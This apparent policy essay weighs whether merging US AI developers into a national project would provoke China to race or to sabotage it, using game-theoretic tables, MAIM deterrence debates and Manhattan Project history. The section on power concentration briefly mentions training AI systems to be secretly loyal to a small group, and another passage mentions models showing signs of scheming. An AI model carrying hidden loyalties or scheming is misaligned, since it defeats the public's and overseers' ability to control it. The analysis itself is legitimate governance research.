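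These numbers are invented, but Beijing has reason to think that the US would more likely consolidate to win the race than for a hold. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a Manhattan Project-like programme its top recommendation, and it did not propose a hold. It also wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts with leading AI and cloud companies, and the defence secretary to give the project's supplies the highest priority rating. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

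The comparison entered official policy in November 2025, when President Trump's executive order creating the Genesis Mission called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The programme itself is more modest. The Energy Department is to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train AI models for science. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed agreements to take part, but they remain separate, competing companies. Chinese officials could learn all this from public documents. But if Washington later merged the companies, those officials would remember that it had compared a much smaller programme to the Manhattan Project, and they could take the merger as a sign of a race.

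Hastings-Woodhouse also expects an American government project would probably aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries. Domestic politics makes this more likely, since a president who wanted to nationalise the companies would have to persuade Congress, and the argument that has worked best is the threat from China. According to The Wire China, American AI companies have used that threat to ask for new power stations, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. Beijing would hear the speeches made to persuade Congress, and they might make a hold harder to negotiate even if the president privately wanted one.

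### Steps that could tell the two apart

A signal of restraint is more useful the less likely a government bent on winning would be to send it. The table below starts after the merger and leaves out the commercial motive, so Beijing sees a 25% chance that Washington wants a hold. Each row shows the effect of one further step taken alone, again with invented numbers.

| American step | Chance that a government bent on winning takes it | Chance that a government wanting a hold takes it | Beijing's new estimate that Washington wants a hold |
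|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the hold before merging | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| Admits Chinese inspectors | 10% | 80% | 73% |
| Caps its computing power under inspection | 5% | 60% | 80% |

A government planning to win might announce the hold first to slow its rival down, since it gives up little by doing so. Beijing has already interpreted an American call for restraint this way. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development and urged Washington to keep its chip controls on China. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called such appeals "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for hobbling a rival, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint (2026). An announcement would be more convincing if it set a ceiling that also bound the United States and came without new measures against China.

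Inviting inspectors is riskier, because they might learn how the project trains its models, which a government trying to win would want to hide. Inspectors would also need to arrive early, because if they were invited a year after the merger, Beijing would wonder what the project had done in the meantime.

If both countries merge their developers at the same time, neither gains a head start. But two governments preparing to race would also do this, so simultaneous mergers provide little evidence of what either government wants.

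A cap on computing power would make the merger look less like preparation for a sprint. If the government limited the merged project to the computing power its biggest member already had, and left the other chips with commercial customers, the project could not train a much larger model than that member could before. But Washington could lift the cap later, so Beijing would want to watch the remaining chips too. The cap would also make the merger less attractive to people who want to pool those chips to gain a lead, and the law might not pass without their support.

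Sharing safety research is another possible signal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authority. Sharing would be least convincing for methods that also make models more useful, since the sender might seem to be giving away old work and keeping the best for itself.

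### Whether a merger would speed up either country

A false signal would matter less if consolidation reduced racing in some other way. In a Forethought research note from December 2024, revised in March 2025, Davidson and Hadshar argue that the size of the American lead is the main influence on how hard the United States races. A country far ahead can slow down at a dangerous moment without being overtaken, so faster American development could reduce racing later by widening the lead. This argument is strongest if the winner takes nearly everything, and if the US government acts rationally and knows how large its lead is.

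A merger might speed up the United States by pooling the companies' computing power, or slow it down by adding bureaucracy and making research less varied. China could respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or by interfering with the American project. The illustration below combines these possibilities and assumes that, without a merger, the United States would reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and China in 30. In the rows where the merger helps, the American project works at half speed for six months while it reorganises, then at one and a half times its old speed.

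| What happens | United States arrives | China arrives | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 24 months | 30 months | US by 6 months |
| Merger helps, China does not respond | 20 months | 30 months | US by 10 months |
| Merger helps, China goes a quarter faster | 20 months | 24 months | US by 4 months |
| Merger helps, China goes half as fast again | 20 months | 20 months | Level |
| Merger slows US by a tenth, China goes a quarter faster | 27 months | 24 months | China by about 3 months |

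The American lead grows only if China responds weakly. Even then, if neither side stops, AI reaches the dangerous level four months earlier than it would have without the merger, which leaves less time for safety research. The merger could still be worthwhile, but only if a hold followed soon.

The US might also not use a larger lead to slow down. Davidson and Hadshar argue that slowing down at the crucial time could become politically harder if the government centralised development to beat China. A president would have to explain why a project that Congress had funded to win was pausing while it was ahead.

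A single project's model weights would probably be harder to steal, because the project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but China would also want them more. One commenter on the note roughly compared a 50% chance of breaking into one central project with a 33% chance at each of three companies, which would give an attacker about a 70% chance of getting at least one company's model. That favours centralising, but it treats a theft from any of the three as equally serious. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could secure two to five projects to a high standard, so it might not need to merge them to prevent theft.

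Another commenter objected that China should want to steal a model of a given capability just as much whoever owned it. The reply was that the American decision to put all its resources into one project would itself convince Beijing that AGI mattered above all else and that Washington meant to dominate. The commenter then pointed out that a government might centralise to make AI safe instead of to beat China. The reply was that this would make a difference but was much less likely, because American politicians already talked so much about beating China.

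### The verdict on centralising and the replies

Davidson and Hadshar are unsure whether centralising would increase racing between the two countries, though they lean towards thinking it would. They tentatively conclude that centralising is probably harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate power.

A single project would have no competitor with both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have much weaker AI than the people running the project. It would also work more closely with the president. Together, these changes would make it easier for a small group to seize power, for instance by training AI systems to be secretly loyal to its members. The government could limit the danger by letting private companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But it could withdraw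 that permission, whereas separate companies have to sell their products to survive.

Davidson and Hadshar's verdict does not settle the case for a two-party deal. They mostly compare one Western project with several in a world without an agreement, so they leave out the proposal's main promised benefit. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, a lower estimate than many supporters of a hold would accept. Someone who put it at 50% might tolerate a greater risk of dictatorship. Davidson and Hadshar reply that centralising might be a mistake even then, because it could make the race with China worse.

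The most developed objection in the comments compares building AGI to drawing balls from an urn, some of them catastrophic. More projects mean more draws. Six projects with an independent 5% risk each would carry a combined risk of about 26%. The reply was that one careful project might "save the bunch" by finding an alignment method that others could use, and that a misaligned system would be less dangerous if well-aligned rivals surrounded it. A participant on that side later wrote that two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six, which fits partial consolidation better than a full merger.

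Another commenter thought the note had missed the best argument for centralising, which was that it would greatly slow progress. The commenter gave the example of nuclear fusion, saying research slowed once one faction won most of the public money for a single type of reactor. Others disputed this history, since the materials that today's fusion companies rely on did not exist in the 1960s. If centralising did slow AI, safety researchers would have more time, but only if China did not use the opportunity to overtake.

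Some people also supported merging American and Chinese development into one global project. The US government can regulate racing between American companies, but neither government can regulate racing between the two countries. Hadshar and Davidson thought the US and China were very unlikely to agree to a merger.

### Whether China is already racing

An American merger could do harm by provoking China to race towards superintelligence, but only if China is not already racing. If it is, China would learn little from the merger, and the merger might help the United States keep up.

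Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public behaviour that clearly suggests it is racing. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who thinks people and organisations linked to the US created almost all of the race narrative. Rendall's co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not independent assessments.

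Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, in areas such as manufacturing, health care and government services, rather than to build AGI (Chan, 2026). Spending plans partly support his view. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

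However, a country may spend little because it does not want superintelligence or because it cannot afford the chips, and the two are hard to tell apart. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference in focus to limits on the industry as well as to Beijing's policy. Those limits could ease, since Chinese chip factories aim to raise output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. American officials therefore have the same trouble judging China's intentions as Beijing would have judging an American merger.

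Chinese companies are more openly ambitious than the government. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made it the company's primary objective. In July 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised billions of dollars for what he called "extreme safety governance".

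China's official statements in September 2026 are harder to reconcile with a relaxed view of its aims. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, described AI as the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and a main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. The next day, the foreign ministry rejected calls for a slowdown, and China's internet regulator updated its safety framework, whose 2025 edition had warned that AI might one day compete with humanity for control. Xi Jinping had said in July that AI must always remain under human control, but he also criticised countries that put their own security above that of others.

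These statements show that the government wants to catch up and refuses to slow down while it is behind, but not that it has a state programme to reach superintelligence first. American Affairs similarly treats Beijing's wish to lead in AI as beyond dispute but argues that Beijing measures success differently from Washington. A secret programme might not appear in public evidence, and what one minister writes in state media is a weak guide to budgets. Even so, the evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI without yet directing its industry towards superintelligence. An American merger could therefore still harden the rivalry.

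### What China has reacted to so far

Neither the Commission's recommendation nor the Genesis Mission has visibly led Beijing to merge its developers. China has reacted most clearly to American actions that changed what it could do or what it faced.

Export controls are the best-documented case. Washington presented its limits on advanced chips as a security measure. Chan writes that the controls of the first Trump administration, and those of October 2022 and 2023, shocked the Chinese party-state and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority. He calls the result a "Manhattan Project-like program" for semiconductors. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but in 2025 Chinese chips made up 41%. Chan thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the longer run.

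This is close to what the security dilemma predicts, since the United States regarded export controls as protective and China mobilised in response. But a merger of American companies would not deprive China of chips, as export controls did, so Beijing might react less strongly to it.

Keeping developers private does not stop China from responding to them. When Anthropic, a private company, released Mythos, a system that can find security flaws automatically, Beijing was alarmed and pressed Chinese companies to match it. Z.AI claimed in August to have done so.

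The Soviet response to the American bomb followed a similar pattern. Stalin's spies told him about the Manhattan Project while it was under way, and he approved a small programme during the war. He turned it into a crash effort only in August 1945, after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima. The comparison is imperfect because the war with Germany had left the Soviet Union few resources for a bomb before then. But both cases suggest that the merger might provoke less of a reaction than the first powerful system it produces.

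### How a national project becomes hard to stop

Suppose Beijing reads the merger correctly and waits. The American project could still turn into something that is hard to hold back.

A consolidated project could be hard to pause because many people would lose something if work stopped. Its budget of tens of billions of dollars would bring jobs to particular states, and their representatives would defend it. The armed forces would start to rely on its models and ask for better ones. Its managers would advance by meeting technical targets, and would rarely be promoted for deciding not to train a model. These groups could resist a pause even if none of them opposed safety.

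Secrecy would make the pressure harder to see and challenge. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to promote secrecy, which would limit public debate about the risks and make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety research. A classified American project would probably also exclude most foreign nationals, who cannot normally get a security clearance. According to Chan, as many as half of the researchers at the leading AI conferences in 2022 were Chinese. Many scientists in the two countries know each other's work, and some know each other personally. If they stopped meeting, each government would have fewer people who could tell it whether the other side's fears about AI were sincere.

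Contact between the US and China on AI is already politically difficult. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, the Union of Concerned Scientists writes that many people in the American AI industry and government strongly oppose cooperating with China, but that Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they learn.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government project stop at set checkpoints unless staff can make a positive case that the next stage is safe. The proposal would also let technical staff send objections to a body that had to resolve them, with a representative speaking for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. These rules would help most if they became law before the project acquired a large budget and military customers. Even then, the people judging the safety case would work for a government that had told the public it needed to win the race.

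### The bomb project after Germany

The United States started the Manhattan Project largely because it feared a German bomb. In 1942 some of the project's leading scientists thought Germany might be ahead. But the German army had concluded early that year that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the German program stayed small. British intelligence had roughly worked this out by early 1944, though the Americans were less sure. In November 1944, Alsos, an American mission that followed the advancing armies to collect evidence about German science, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a weapon.

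The Manhattan Project did not slow down, and it tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in December 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. He later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. If his memory was accurate, Groves already saw the Soviets as a rival more than a year before Germany surrendered.

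Cost added to the pressure. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the war economy, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that if the project failed, it would face relentless investigation. Secrecy also kept objections from reaching decision-makers. In July about 70 scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering surrender terms. The petition passed through Groves's office and did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

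Japan was still fighting, which is a strong reason not to attribute the Manhattan Project's continuation entirely to bureaucratic momentum. American planners had discussed Japanese targets as early as 1943, so the project's purpose had never been limited to Germany. But the case does show how long a mistaken estimate of a rival can last inside a secret project, and how little the project changed when evidence corrected the estimate.

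Secrecy increased after the war, even between allies. British scientists had helped design the bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off nearly all sharing of nuclear information with Britain. The weapons laboratories also gained political influence. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore met President Carter and argued against a complete ban on nuclear tests, which his government was negotiating with Britain and the Soviet Union. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos later claimed credit for changing Carter's mind. He may have exaggerated, since the ban had other opponents, but Carter never completed the treaty.

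Such institutions do not always win. In 1963 the American military accepted the Partial Test Ban Treaty after President Kennedy promised to continue underground tests and keep the laboratories well funded. A government could get a national AI project to accept a hold in the same way, by paying it to do safety research in the meantime, but this might result in a larger project that was ready to resume at short notice.

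### Whether a state would be easier to restrain

However, a state already alarmed by AI may be easier to restrain than companies under market pressure. A company that stops training loses customers and investors to its competitors, although some did pause training in 2026. A government can fund a project that earns nothing. Commenters on Davidson and Hadshar's note added that a central project that found signs of scheming in a model could take the time to investigate, and that fewer people would have to agree to stop the project. Hadshar and Davidson accepted that a single project might be much easier to stop than many.

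South Africa provides some evidence that one decision can end a weapons programme when one government controls all of it. Its government secretly built six nuclear weapons during the 1970s and 1980s. F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme to end after he became president in 1989, and workers had dismantled the bombs by 1991. But Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so South Africa no longer thought it needed the weapons. The United States and China would have to stop while their rivalry continued.

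An alarmed government also has a reason to hurry, rather than stop, if it fears its rival's AI more than losing control of its own. Both governments were worried mainly about each other. Chen's article listed threats to Communist Party rule, infrastructure, data and the military, and he considered AI especially dangerous if foreign adversaries exploited it. Trump wrote in September 2026 that only China was happy about opposition to AI and datacentres.

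The reply is therefore strongest if a government comes to fear AI itself before it merges its developers. It could then write the hold into the project's founding law, choose leaders who believe in it and avoid promising Congress a victory. If the government merged the developers first and became frightened of its own AI a few years later, it would have to impose the hold on an organisation whose staff, suppliers and military customers had been working to win.

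## How consolidation could provoke preventive action

If Beijing decided that an American national project aimed to win the AI race, it could speed up its own AI development or try to stop the American project by sabotage or attack. Scholars call the second response preventive action. It differs from pre-emption, in which a state strikes because it thinks it is about to be attacked. A state that acts preventively may face no immediate danger, but it expects its rival to become much stronger and wants to do damage before that happens. Washington could reason the same way about a Chinese project. The examples here mostly treat China as the possible attacker because the United States is ahead.

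### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) identifies the commitment problem as one reason sensible governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. A rising state can promise not to use its future strength against a rival, but once it is strong, nobody can make it keep the promise. The rival knows this and may choose to fight while its chances are still good, even if neither side has misjudged the other.

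Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which shows why large, rapid shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones. A rising state can make up for each small shift with a concession, but when power shifts quickly, even giving up everything today may not make up for what its rival expects to lose later.

A simple version treats everything the two countries dispute as worth 1. If China attacks, it wins the whole stake with probability p and otherwise gets nothing, and the attack costs it c. Attacking is therefore worth p − c. If China waits, the United States will later command a share q of the stake and leave China with 1 − q. China gives a weight of d to the future and 1 − d to the present. The most the United States can offer now is the whole of today's stake, so waiting is worth at most

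(1 − d) + d(1 − q)

which simplifies to 1 − dq. China does better by attacking if p − c is larger than this.

Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of success and lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.2, and China gives future payoffs a weight of 0.9. The table compares three situations using illustrative numbers.

| Situation | Attack now | Wait, at best |
|---|---|---|
| China expects the US share to reach 95% | 0.40 | 0.145 |
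| A credible hold keeps the US share at 50% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| The US share will reach 95%, but an attack costs 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.145 |

China attacks in the first situation and waits in the other two. At the original cost, it attacks once the expected US share passes two thirds. Its choice therefore also depends on whether it trusts the hold to last. If it expects the US share to be 50% under a lasting hold and 95% under a failed one, it waits only when it thinks the hold has at least about a 63% chance of lasting.

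Waiting would usually be worth less than these figures, because the United States is unlikely to offer China everything today. If the two countries split today's stake evenly, waiting in the first situation is worth only 0.095.

The formula may also overstate the value of attacking, because it assumes that a successful attack has a permanent effect, when an attack on an AI project would probably only delay it. Suppose each period is a year, and a successful attack gives China the whole stake for the length of the delay, after which the American share rises to 95% anyway. Attacking is then worth about 0.06 if the delay lasts five years, so China would wait, and 0.20 if it lasts ten, so China would attack. The break-even point is a little under eight years. A shorter delay could still be worthwhile if China used it to catch up, because the American share would then be smaller when the race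 resumed.

### How far AI would shift the balance

A share of 95% implies an extraordinary shift in power. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research institute, writes that people who expect such a shift attribute four capabilities to AGI. These are military and cyber power that other states cannot resist, defences that can stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools that can manipulate a rival's politics.

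In another chapter of the same book, Fearon, who set out the commitment problem in 1995, doubts that AI would shift power so far. He argues that a country able to destroy some of an invader's cities is dangerous to invade, however strong the invader's economy or army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. To escape this vulnerability, a country with AGI would have to find and destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in an operation it could never test at full scale. Meanwhile, the rival would be changing how it hid and protected them.

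If Fearon is right, China's nuclear weapons would protect its most important interests however far behind it fell in AI. In the example, that might keep the American share nearer 50% than 95%, and China would have no reason to attack. He concludes that fear of the other side getting AGI first does not justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

Leaders act on what they believe. Mueller thinks expectations about AGI affect stability more than AGI's actual effects do. Rendall and colleagues add that unfounded worries about a disarming first strike could still make states quick to act in a crisis. They also object to Fearon's reluctance to speculate about superintelligence, because a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily unlikely.

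Another way to solve the commitment problem would be to make a binding promise. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers one in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The United States could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a system without that restriction. He doubts Washington would accept such a strict limit. China would also have to check that the restriction worked, which nobody can yet do reliably.

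The United States might also choose not to use a decisive advantage. Delaney points out that using an advantage large enough to guarantee victory could still harm the United States badly, for instance if a few Chinese nuclear weapons survived. But China would be relying on the good sense of future American leaders, which is the situation the commitment problem describes.

### How a merger changes the calculation

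Consolidation affects every term in the inequality. It probably raises q, the share that China expects the United States to command, because pooled computing power could speed up the American effort and Beijing would probably see the merger as a bid to win. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI that an American company had built. That doubt now makes peace more likely, and they would have less reason for it if the government ran the project.

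The effect on p, the chance that an attack succeeds, is harder to predict. If the merger brought the best researchers, models and chips together, an attacker would have fewer targets. Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively, and he advises against creating single points of failure. But a government can guard a few sites much better than competing companies can guard many. The government could also merge the management and leave the datacentres scattered, which would keep some of the industry's present protection.

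The cost c would probably rise, because an attack on a government facility is more plainly an act of war than an attack on a company, and a president would find it harder not to respond. Mueller thinks the threat of retaliation does much to discourage large attacks on either country, but is less convincing against small or ambiguous ones. An attacker that expects to stay anonymous may not fear retaliation at all. Moving the project to a remote, guarded site could lower c again, because an attack there would kill fewer civilians and the attacker might expect a milder response.

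A merger could also raise d. If it brought the dangerous level of capability forward from five years away to two, China's years of weakness would start sooner and count for more in its decision.

The next table combines some of these effects, keeping d at 0.9. The numbers are again invented.

| American AI industry | p | c | q | Attack now | Wait, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
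| One project, not yet well defended | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.145 |
| One project, well defended | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.145 |
| One project under a credible hold, not yet well defended | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

China would hold off on preventive action while the United States had several companies, and again once the government had fortified the merged project. The danger is greatest in between, when Washington has announced the merger and gathered the targets but has not finished protecting them. China would know that its opportunity would soon end, which would give it another reason to act early.

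The original proposal makes this period longer by putting the hold after the merger. A government could shorten it by protecting sites before combining them or by agreeing on the hold first. But Beijing might see early protection as preparation for a confrontation. Mueller considers most defensive measures less threatening than weapons because they give a state little power to attack.

### The case for deterrence by sabotage

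In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that threats of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that a state would feel threatened by a rival's superintelligence because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. States would therefore threaten to disable any project that seemed close to superintelligence, and no government would try to win outright, knowing that the attempt would invite sabotage. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being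 destroyed in return.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that something like MAIM already exists and that governments should make it more stable. It recommends that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build datacentres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. It opposes a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because such a project assumes that rivals would accept permanent inferiority instead of acting to prevent it. This objection applies directly to a national project whose purpose is to win.

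Delaney breaks the claim into three premises and gives each a rough probability. He sees a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it would act and delay American development by at least six months. If it did, he sees a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together these give about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, slows AI development by six months or more.

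A merger would probably raise the first of these figures. It might lower the last, because a government that had promised victory to its public would find it harder to give way.

### Objections to MAIM and the replies

In one of Barnett and Scher's four scenarios, the threat of sabotage deters each side. They think this is stable only if governments can observe and disrupt one another's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from getting the models, but weak enough to let rival governments see in and interfere.

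Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American development fairly closely, and thinks progress over months or years would leave time to respond. But he says a research breakthrough could be sudden, and that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Beijing might therefore have good information about an American project and still misjudge where it was heading.

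A classified national project would probably make it harder for rivals to detect what a country was building. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might want the United States not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could still see its work. But better security is one of the main reasons to merge developers, and a government would struggle to gain it while keeping the project visible to rivals.

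Critics also argue that MAIM has no clear red line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nobody could overlook a nuclear attack, the act that triggers retaliation in nuclear deterrence. AI improves gradually, and no single training run marks the moment when a rival becomes a mortal threat. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* holds that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond when someone crosses it. MIRI concludes that the original MAIM proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

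Delaney acknowledges that a country could add chips and enlarge its training runs so gradually that its rival never found an obvious moment to act. But he argues that an ambiguous red line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if none ever did. He adds that a state can reveal its red line by escalating slowly, which leaves time to negotiate before open war.

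Consolidation could create the red line that critics say is missing. AI capabilities improve gradually, but a law creating a national project would pass on a particular day, and every government would know about it. Beijing might find it easier to threaten action against the founding of such a project than against a level of capability that neither side can measure. If Beijing made that threat, Washington could cross the line by merging its companies, even if it wanted a hold.

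The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who regard deterrence as promising, warn that frontier projects, such as a well-defended national project, might become highly resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. A rival could then threaten only military strikes, a situation they think would be dangerously unstable. In the earlier table, strong defences made an attack less likely to succeed and waiting more attractive. But if China decided to act anyway, the milder options would no longer work and it might begin with a strike.

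The country under attack might not recognize a limited strike as limited. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to hit the American mainland with long-range missiles that the United States would know were non-nuclear. China might hold back for that reason. But the United States might also dismiss a serious Chinese threat as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

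In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics of the original strategy six months after it appeared. They maintain that no superpower would stay passive while a rival made its lead in AI permanent. They argue that capable states would threaten sabotage anyway, so the useful question is how to make the threats less dangerous. According to Delaney, they also say that the comparison with mutual assured destruction was loose and that their argument does not depend on it. This answers much of the criticism that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. But two governments with different ideas of where the red line lies could still end up in a conflict that neither intended.

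*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

### When RAND expects an attack

RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that create pressure for preventive war and applies them to AGI. The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low, but that an attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a rival's.

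This finding reverses the usual worry about consolidation, because the state to fear most would be the winner, which might attack a follower that was about to catch up. In the two-party case, an American project that reached AGI first could have a stronger motive to strike the Chinese project than China had to strike the American one. If China had merged its developers by then, the targets would also be concentrated in fewer organizations. China could foresee this, which would make an American lead look more threatening.

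The risk depends heavily on what leaders think AI can do. In his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark of Anthropic concludes from the RAND paper that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make a preventive attack more likely, but that keeping them ignorant seems indefensible. Supporters of a hold face the same problem, because they need both governments to take superintelligence seriously enough to stop short of it, and a government that does so has more reason to fear a rival's project.

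China may also be less interested in attacking than the inequality assumes. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy their work and put it to better use. In that case, China would want to spy on American developers, and disrupting them might even hurt its own interests. But a national project that stopped publishing and guarded its models closely could make this strategy unworkable by leaving China too little to copy.

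Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, and they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. An AI race could also aggravate the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. If war had already broken out there, attacking AI facilities would seem a much smaller escalation.

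Mueller describes three broad ways a state can try to prevent an attack. It can protect its AI industry so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival and offer it benefits so that an attack seems unnecessary. Protection costs money immediately and may slow the state's own AI development. Threats must be believable, and the state must be able to identify its attacker. Reassurance is difficult between countries that distrust each other, and in his view a state that looks threatening cannot quickly change that impression by showing restraint.

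These approaches can also undermine one another. A state could deliberately leave its AI facilities open to attack to show that it will not exploit its lead, but this would sacrifice protection. Mueller thinks this would be hard for the United States today, partly because several private companies own the facilities. A national project would let the government make that choice itself. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. That would be difficult for a president asking Congress to pay for a project because of its military benefits.

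*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on resilience by strengthening its AI industry against disruption and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down, so it doesn't require merging developers or reaching an agreement with China.

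### How fear of sabotage could lead to a deal

The same fear could also make a hold easier to reach. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint was worth 4 to each side and racing alone was worth 5. Suppose the other side might respond to racing with an attack that left both countries with nothing. Racing would then be worth 5 multiplied by the chance that no attack came. A 20% chance of attack would reduce that to 4, the value of holding, and any higher chance would make holding better.

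The threat of sabotage can also limit the country that makes it. If China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, Washington would probably escalate. Delaney argues that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for American restraint. Both countries would then want verification, because reliable checks would show each that it had no need to attack. He adds that an American president could present the slowdown as a response to the dangers of AI, which would be easier to defend at home than appearing to give in to a threat.

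On this path, fear would lead to an agreement. Barnett and Scher list this transition among the questions they want researchers to study. Merging developers might help produce such a deal, because threatening a government achieves little if it cannot make its own developers stop. The fear does not depend on a merger, though, because China could threaten private datacentres too.

A deal made under threat would also have weaknesses. If either country came to believe that its project was protected well enough to ignore the threat, it would have less reason to keep its word. Each would also want to keep its means of sabotage ready during the hold, and the other might discover them and take them as proof of bad faith. Fear could lead the two governments to make a deal, but they would need verification and continuing benefits to stay in it.

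Whether a world of mutual threats is desirable depends on more than strategic judgements. Delaney compares a negotiated slowdown, a war that turns nuclear and an American race that China never interrupts. A reader who thinks alignment is almost impossible without a long pause might accept a considerable risk of conflict to get one, while someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy, or that nuclear war is by far the worst outcome, would not.

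### The strike on China that the United States decided against

The United States considered preventive action against China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. President Kennedy was alarmed by the prospect of a Chinese bomb. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his test ban treaty negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or tolerate American action. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, showed no interest.

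Officials in Washington kept studying the idea. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a small Chinese nuclear force would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack that would cause serious political damage or carry high military risks. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They left open the possibility of a strike if war with China broke out for another reason. China tested its bomb the following month.

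The inequality fits this decision well. The United States expected to remain far stronger than China, so q was low. An attack could have led to a wider war in Asia, so c was high. The chance of success was uncertain because American analysts did not fully understand the Chinese programme. They expected the first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. Although China had a single state programme, outsiders could not easily understand or destroy it.

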